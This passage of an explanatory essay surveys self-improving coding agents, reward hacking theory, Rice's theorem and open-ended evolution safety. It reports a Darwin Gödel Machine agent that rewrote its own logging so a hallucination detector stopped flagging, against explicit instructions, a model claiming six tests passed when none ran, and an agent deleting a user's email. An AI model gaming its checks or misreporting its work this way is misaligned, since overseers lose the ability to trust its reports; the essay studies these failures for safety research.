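| HGM: the pooled results of the agent's clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only weakly, accounting for between 7% and 20% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Some of the weakness may come from measurement noise, which lowers a correlation even if real ability matters a great deal. On a test of 60 tasks, the score of an agent that truly solves half of all tasks will vary by about 6.5 percentage points either way.

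HGM's estimate for an agent is the number of successes by the agent and all its descendants, together called its clade, divided by their number of attempts. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent P solves 30 and its two children solve 24 and 21, while agent Q solves 24 and its two children solve 33 and 36. P scores higher than Q, but HGM would be more likely to breed from Q because Q's clade has 93 successes in 180 attempts, compared with 75 for P's. HGM chooses partly at random, and more so when it has few results, so that a couple of early failures don't rule an agent out.

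Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the correlations, because the estimate would otherwise have included the result it was meant to predict. The comparison is still limited because each search produced its own family tree, so the three rows describe different agents. Without the weighting, HGM's lead shrinks on SWE-bench, where its correlation is 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41 for the other two, but grows on Polyglot.

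HGM also tests one agent on one task at a time, and can stop testing an unpromising child after a few failures. With the same models and starting agent, and 800 task attempts each, HGM took 517 hours of processor time on 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the DGM took 1,231. HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that HGM uses less processor time than that it finds better agents.

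A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that had played no part in the search, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. So the agent also improved on tasks it had not seen, by about two thirds as many percentage points as on the tasks used to select it.

Wang and colleagues connect this to Schmidhuber's design with a theorem. A search that knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that trials can be repeated under the same conditions, and that proofs use no resources. It therefore shows what the pooled score is meant to approximate, but not how close it comes. Because the descendants' success is also a benchmark score, neither the theorem nor the correlations can establish whether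 the benchmark measures what its users want.

### The agent that defeated its detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in the agents. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool's input and output without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the work, the false record stayed in the text that the agent worked from, so the agent later took it as evidence that its code was correct.

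The researchers wrote a detector for such claims and ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new score. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for making no false claims. If it made none, it could earn up to one more for actually using tools whenever it called the model, so the highest possible average was 2.

One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the metric. Its ancestors had first improved how they recorded tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting the model's claim to have used a tool when none had run. The model can still invent results, but deleting them keeps the agent from relying on them later.

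Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. The detector relied on information that the agent's code wrote to its logs, and the agent had rewritten that part of its code, so the detector no longer flagged anything. According to Sakana AI, the agent had explicit instructions not to do this.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. They report, without giving counts, that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code evidently reduced the cheating but did not remove its cause, which was that the evaluator judged each candidate on evidence the candidate itself supplied.

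It isn't clear that the model meant to deceive anyone. The comments in the rewritten code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format, a common kind of tidying among programmers. Selection works the same way whether or not anyone intended the exploit, as with the Avida organisms that evaded Ofria's test.

The researchers noticed because the archive keeps every change along with its line of descent, so they could read what had produced the perfect score. That was easy with two modifications and a suspicious score, but an agent with fifty modifications and a score of 1.8 would have been much harder to catch. Sakana AI also says that more work is needed to prevent such attempts.

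### Faults in the benchmark itself

Zhang and colleagues found no comparable cheating in the DGM's main experiments. They read the logs and the modifications because o1 had access to SWE-bench's private tests when it proposed improvements, and might have suggested writing the answers into the agent. The good results on Polyglot are also evidence against this kind of cheating.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were also faulty and rejected correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the benchmark because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, and they didn't want to waste computing on impossible ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of those it audited.

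That is about 82 problems. The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the other 362. But even if all 362 were sound, one problem in six would still have a faulty test.

This is the opposite of the problem with GenProg, whose tests accepted broken programs. A test that rejects good work makes the scores too low, and in a search it can also change which agents are selected. Suppose a task asks for a function that reports an error, and the test also requires a particular wording that the task never mentions. An agent that solves the problem sensibly but words the error differently fails, while an agent that happens to guess the wording passes and becomes more likely to be chosen as a parent. Selection then favours guessing the tests' unstated requirements, or drawing on a language model's memory of the published answer. Zhang and colleagues thought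 it likely that models had seen SWE-bench in training.

Memorization and faulty tests cannot easily account for the whole rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the starting agent and the evolved one used the same language model and were run on the same tests. But the audit does make small gaps between agents less meaningful, such as the two-task difference between HGM and the DGM.

### Agents that rewrite the rewriting

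In the DGM, people wrote the step that turns a failed task into a proposal for improvement. They designed it for coding, and no agent could change it. Jenny Zhang, who led the DGM project, also led *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which removed this restriction. A *hyperagent* is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

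They ran it on two new kinds of task at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and in the other, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tasks.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
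| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review are less bad than they look, because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Random guessing in that format would have been right half the time. The fairer comparison is with the DGM that people had adapted by hand, which hyperagents beat slightly, but not by a statistically significant margin. They seem to have replaced the human adaptation without improving on it, and on Polyglot they did about as well as the original DGM.

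Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the skill of rewriting carries over to a new subject. They took meta agents from these runs, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve a task agent that graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the grader's score rose from 0.0 to 0.620, while the original meta agent produced no improvement. The transferred agents had built useful tools, including a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had failed and why.

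Starting from the transferred agents helped more at first than in the long run. When the whole system ran for 200 iterations, it reached 0.640 from the transferred agents and 0.610 from scratch, and the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

In these experiments the hyperagents still couldn't change how the system picked parents or scored them. An appendix presents preliminary work in which they may change the rule for picking parents. By contrast, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes Dream-RSI, a system that improves its own exploration strategy and leaves the coding agent unchanged. It tests the strategy on simulations built from the history of earlier searches.

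Letting a system change how it picks parents threatens the result less than letting it change the scoring. A bad rule for picking parents wastes the search budget on poor agents, but their low scores reveal the problem. If agents can change how they are scored, the scores may no longer reveal a problem, as happened with the detector. Zhang and colleagues kept both parent selection and scoring fixed, partly for safety. They also ran all code in isolated containers, withheld the final test tasks from the agents and published their logs. They acknowledged that the agents could still game the tasks used in training.

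Other successors keep the criterion out of the agent's reach in different ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE<sup>2</sup>, which keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) use separate tasks to guide the search and to measure the result. Their system compares how all the agents so far have handled the same task before it proposes a change. They wanted to combine the agents' abilities because, in one run of an earlier method, the population as a whole had solved nine more of 60 tasks than the best single agent.

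They used 60 SWE-bench tasks for the search and held out 140. After the search, they tested the chosen agent five more times on the 60 so that one lucky score would not decide the published figure. Over all 200 tasks it solved 72.1%, 3.2 points more than the earlier method achieved with the same models and starting agent. On Polyglot it solved 96.7%, a lead of 5.9 points. These figures can't be compared with the DGM's 50.0% and 30.7% because the language models were newer. The agent also led on the held-out tasks, which makes a lucky choice of agent an unlikely explanation. But those tasks also come from SWE-bench Verified, and an agent that has learned to satisfy one faulty test may do well on others like it.

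## Why measured success and intended success come apart

An agent may score highly on SWE-bench because of skill, luck or faulty tests, and a search that keeps the highest scorers favours all three. How much this matters depends largely on how big the errors in the score can get.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose every candidate program has a true value, which is what the designer cares about, and a score equal to that value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A search tries 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

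The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.24 on average. Each score is the sum of two such numbers, a value and an error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the winner scores about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6, on average. The value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the winner's value is only about 2.3.

The designer will be disappointed, but the search has still worked. A candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, and even a search with a perfect evaluator would have found one worth only 3.24. If the errors are random, a second test will give the winner about 2.3 and correct the mistake, but if they come from a gap in the evaluator, the winner will score 4.6 every time.

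Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. When errors in the measure are normally distributed, the effect is mild, because a higher score still means a better program on average.

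The gap between measured and intended success becomes severe when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x, for any x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, about two will have errors above 500, while nearly all the candidates' true values lie between −3.5 and 3.5. The largest error almost always decides the winner, so the winner's true value averages about 0, the same as that of a candidate picked at random.

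An evaluator exploit can act like such an error. Suppose 99 programs in 100 have scores exactly equal to their value, and the hundredth uses an exploit. The amount an exploit adds to the score varies widely, but it is always far more than any real improvement could add. The table gives the average value of the winner.

| Candidates tried | Normal errors | One exploit per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
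| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With normal errors, a longer search always helps. With exploits, a short search does slightly better than it would with normal errors, because most small samples contain no exploit and the scores are otherwise exact. But searching beyond about 25 candidates makes the result worse, even though the winning score keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in experiments where the true reward rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept improving.

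The table may make evolutionary search look better than it is, because the search creates new programs from its highest scorers and so spreads an exploit once it has appeared. The table is also based on the assumption that exploits are no worse than other programs. A program that schedules only 3 of 300 transactions is worse, because it scores well by leaving out the work its user needed.

### When a proxy can never mislead

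Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can be sure that improving a proxy will never make the true result worse. They studied reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions and a reward function scores what the agent does. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

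J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room it cleans earns a fixed reward.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
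|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

So a proxy can sometimes safely ignore a room or a difference between rooms, but only while the robot's policy is fixed in advance. If the robot can act at random, the proxy in the top row is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true measure, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure. The first robot is worse but scores higher on the proxy.

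Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

The robot also shows why. A mixture policy cleans the whole house with probability λ and otherwise does nothing. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the true reward rises steadily from 0 to 3 and the proxy reward from 0 to 2. Cleaning only the kitchen earns the same true reward as the mixture with λ = 1/3, but the same proxy reward as λ = 0. A mixture between these, such as λ = 1/6, therefore has a lower true reward than the kitchen policy (0.5 against 1) but a higher proxy reward (0.33 against 0). The two rewards avoid such conflicts only if every policy matches the same mixture on both, in which case they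 rank all policies alike.

This argument uses policies that make one random choice at the start and then stick to it. The theorem also covers policies that make a new random choice at every step, because an agent's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and is therefore also linear.

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help avoid hacking, since both sets still contain a continuous range of mixtures. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, every true reward has some non-trivial unhackable proxy. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually until two policies that it ranked differently are tied and about to swap places. The new reward function no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of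 any pair.

Programs that use no random numbers and stay below a fixed length form a finite set, so an unhackable proxy can exist for a search over them. But the proof that one exists starts from the true reward, which the designer was unable to write down.

An unhackable proxy can also produce a bad result. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a program that computes x² and 0 for any other, and the proxy is the number of right answers at x = 0 and x = 1. Every correct program gets the top score of 2, so no wrong program can score higher and the proxy is unhackable. The search may still return ADD x, which also scores 2, because the definition of unhackability allows ties. If the score also rewards brevity, ADD x scores higher than every correct program and the proxy becomes hackable.

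Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would wash fewer dishes but solve climate change, though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward also does not necessarily lead to hacking. They cite a study that trained agents on imperfect rewards and found hacking in five of nine settings.

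*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward, and it counts optimising such a proxy as reward hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. If we treat the starting program as the base, a patch that leaves libtiff worse than the faulty original is reward hacking. A search for x² that starts with a useless program and ends with ADD x is not, because the result is no worse than the starting program. This definition seems closer to what most people fear, although it doesn't cover a search that merely wastes its budget.

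Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the result before using it. The table of exploits shows how limiting optimisation can help, but the best stopping point depends on how common exploits are, which the designer seldom knows.

### What inspection can settle

A designer who can't trust the score might inspect the winning program. Rice's theorem (1953) limits what inspection can achieve. No general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a certain behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

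To see why, take any program P and put it inside another:

```
Q(x):
    run P
    return x * x
```

Suppose a program Q takes a number x, runs another program P, and then returns x². Q computes x² if P eventually stops, and otherwise never returns anything. A procedure that could always determine whether a program computes x² would therefore also determine whether P stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The same argument applies to harm. If Q's last line instead deletes the user's files, and P is confined so that it can't touch them itself, Q is dangerous only if P stops.

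The theorem rules out a procedure that accepts any program, always answers and is always right. Designers can give up one of these requirements. They can ask a bounded question, such as whether the program deletes a file in its first million steps on a given input, and answer it by running the program in isolation. The result applies only to that input, and the program may behave differently on others, as Ofria's organisms did outside their test environment.

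Researchers can also restrict the language in which programs are written. In the squaring example, the three instructions can build only polynomials, so multiplying out a program's formula shows whether it computes x². Another option is a cautious checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe, including many harmless ones. Often it is simplest to remove a program's access to the target files, because then nobody has to predict whether it will delete them.

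Rice's theorem is about ideal machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle we could run a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup> states, so this makes little practical difference.

The theorem implies that for any given checker, some programs will defeat it, but it does not imply that the particular program a designer is examining will do so. Once people looked at the always-empty list and the kernels that returned old memory, they readily understood them.

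### A clear criterion that nobody can compute

An endless search needs a criterion that it can't exhaust. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found one by evolving programs that name ever larger numbers. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) explains the model and uses it as an example.

Each organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and only one exists at a time. A mutation is a randomly chosen program that takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. Shorter mutations are more likely to be chosen. If the new organism outputs a larger number than the old one, it replaces it.

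The task rewards ingenuity because a short program can produce an enormous number only by using a powerful idea. Four characters are enough to write 9999, but 9^9^9, which takes five, has more than 369 million digits. Loops can produce larger numbers, and loops that build other loops can produce larger ones still. The largest number that a program of n bits can produce, known as the *busy beaver* function, eventually outgrows anything that a fixed formula or algorithm can calculate, so no single trick will always be enough.

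Chaitin showed that his evolving program improves much faster than exhaustive search. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe its overhead compared with a direct solution as quadratic. If the direct solution took 100 steps, evolution would take roughly 10,000, while an exhaustive search of 100-bit programs would cover about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates.

The aim and the criterion are the same here, so an organism cannot satisfy one without the other. But nobody can run the model. Before two numbers can be compared, it must be known whether the new organism will ever produce one or will run forever, and the mutation may also run forever. Turing proved that no program can settle this question in every case, so the model needs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers it correctly.

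A time limit of T steps would make the model computable, but it would also prevent any organism from naming a number above 10<sup>T</sup>, because a program can't write more than T digits in T steps. Raising the limit now and then would let the search go past that bound, but at any moment the current limit would still discard some good organisms for being slow, and the best organisms in this model tend to be very slow.

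### Undecidability in open-ended evolution

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues ask whether something similar is true of all open-ended evolution. They consider systems that follow a fixed program from a known starting state, and they call a state *adapted* if a short program can compute a description of the environment from it. *Strong open-ended evolution* means that complexity rises without limit and never falls by much.

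The result depends on how we measure complexity. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on produces ever longer numbers, which few people would call evolution. The paper therefore uses three measures that give low values to both random and very regular strings, and that count only meaningful structure.

There is a proof that if a system keeps adapting to its environment and its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted. Any algorithm can identify only a finite number of these times, even with a complete description of the system and its environment.

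The reason is that such a list would give every adapted state a simple description. Anyone could reconstruct the state from the system's program, the program that makes the list, and the state's position on it, such as 5,207. The two programs never change, so all the later states would share the same limited structure and differ only in position. Infinitely many positions are numbers without any pattern, which add almost nothing to these measures. The complexity of the states at those positions could grow no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the position, which is only about 6 at position 10<sup>18</sup>. Complexity would therefore keep falling back, which contradicts the definition.

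The result is strong, but nobody has built the kind of system it describes. The only example they give is a version of Chaitin's model, which itself needs the oracle. Real searches also stop, so their adapted times form a finite list, and someone who waits for a million-step run to finish can write that list down. The theorem applies to endless runs, for which no algorithm can provide the whole list. They conjecture that the result extends to every suitable measure of complexity, but they note that a known method for generating complex strings may contradict this.

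The theorem shows that a designer can't use the rules of a strongly open-ended process to calculate everything it will achieve. An undecidable list of adapted states doesn't mean that a system is dangerous, because being adapted has nothing to do with being harmful.

### Control and creativity

It is unclear how anyone can keep an open-ended search safe if nobody can foresee what it will find. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. The reward in an ordinary search translates the designer's aim almost directly, whereas in an open-ended search it is closer to a guess about which conditions will produce something good.

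They illustrate this by imagining that natural evolution had been meant to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about art and justice. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people departing from what evolution selected for. Much AI safety work is meant to prevent this kind of departure. A designer who wants agents to surpass the incentives of the search therefore can't also demand that they follow those incentives faithfully.

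The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because people judge the outcome by values that the same process gave them. A designer who wanted people to have as many descendants as possible would consider birth control a failure.

Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without controlling the pest they were meant to eat. One difference may be that the fox breeders chose the parents of every generation, while nobody could choose which toads bred. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, a MAP-Elites search must find good solutions in a list of desired cells without ever finding good ones in a list of forbidden cells.

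*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety check on an open-ended system may not cover what the system produces later, since later artifacts are by definition harder to predict. It also claims that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third.

The point about checks seems right, but it needs a further assumption, because a surprising artifact can be harmless. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. They support the triangle mainly with examples, such as a fast-growing collection of add-ons for the OpenClaw agent in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth outpaced security in one case, not that it always must. In another example, an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's email after losing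 an instruction to ask first. This was a serious failure, but an agent can lose an instruction during an ordinary task, without any open-ended search.

They suggest confining the search to behaviour close to what is already known to be safe, or limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last. Hughes and colleagues likewise hope to borrow methods from reinforcement learning that restrict exploration or penalise large side effects. Such limits could also block stepping stones like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in some Avida populations. A filter that rejects artifacts for being dangerous rather than for performing poorly might block fewer of them, but nobody can know in advance which discoveries it will prevent.

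Sheth and colleagues also answer objections to their argument. One is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a longer or freer one. Another is that open-ended methods make AI systems safer by exposing their weaknesses. They accept this, and Rainbow Teaming is a good example. But people chose what that search looked for and used its results to improve a separate model, so we can infer little from its benefit about a search that sets its own direction.

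The last objection is that safety measures may not work at all, or may hold back valuable research. The reply is that the goal is early analysis rather than broad restrictions, and that identifying risks early could prevent hasty overregulation later. This addresses the worry about holding back research better than the worry that the measures won't work. On the second worry, the reply offers a research programme rather than results.

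### Two collections of surprises

Theorems can show that failures are possible, but people often turn to the two large collections of cases for examples of actual failures. For one of them, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
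| Misspecified fitness functions | In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the winner had every atom at the same point |
| Unintended debugging | A program for five-in-a-row won by playing so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed |
| Exceeded expectations | A six-legged robot that was not to use its feet turned over and walked on its elbows |
| Convergence with biology | Soft simulated bodies evolved opposing muscles and crawled like inchworms |

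In the first two groups, measured success differed from intended success. In the third, evolution found legitimate solutions the researchers had not expected. The fourth is mixed, because some of its lifelike results were unwelcome. For example, when one experiment let evolution set its own mutation rate, it turned mutation off, which avoided harm in the short run but prevented later improvement.

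Dharna and colleagues published their collection in August 2026 as a sequel that covers machine learning more widely. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are newly documented and come directly from the researchers involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, sometimes with details added by the people concerned. The accounts fall into five overlapping groups: superhuman performance, gaming a training signal, escaping intended constraints, failures that recur in models trained on internet-scale data, and surprises that helped science. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests staged to see whether a system would deceive or threaten someone, because they wanted surprises that arose during other research.

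A famous case from outside the 2018 collection shows how much such groupings depend on the observer. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, one evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. This radio receiver would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers, so such a room would have made a good held-out test. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) adds that even the circuits that followed the rules were often impossible to understand.

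The radio relied on stray signals, which spoiled it as an oscillator, so an engineer who needed an oscillator would call it an evaluator exploit. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* treats it as a discovery, because evolution had built a sensor that nobody had designed. According to the summary in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, they knew of only one earlier device whose sensors had arisen similarly, an electrochemical "ear" by Gordon Pask. They also doubted that a simulation could produce such a sensor, since a simulated circuit can respond only to influences its programmer has included.

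One case can refute the claim that something cannot happen, and designers can learn from a few dozen which gaps to look for. But these cases can't show how often surprises occur, because nobody knows how many experiments researchers have run or what share of the surprises they reported. Suppose they had run 100,000 evolutionary experiments by the time of the 2018 collection. The rate would be about 1 in 1,100 if the 90 stories submitted were the only surprises, and about 1 in 11 if only one surprise in 100 reached the editors.

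Editors prefer striking stories, which makes exploits look more dramatic than they usually are, but other biases leave exploits out. Researchers can submit only the ones they noticed, and Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually present the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. So the collections don't show that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, as Dharna and colleagues claim they do, though it may well be. Studies that count failures among a known number of runs, such as those of GPU kernels, are better evidence of frequency for the tasks they cover. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would supply some of the missing numbers but still omit exploits that nobody noticed.
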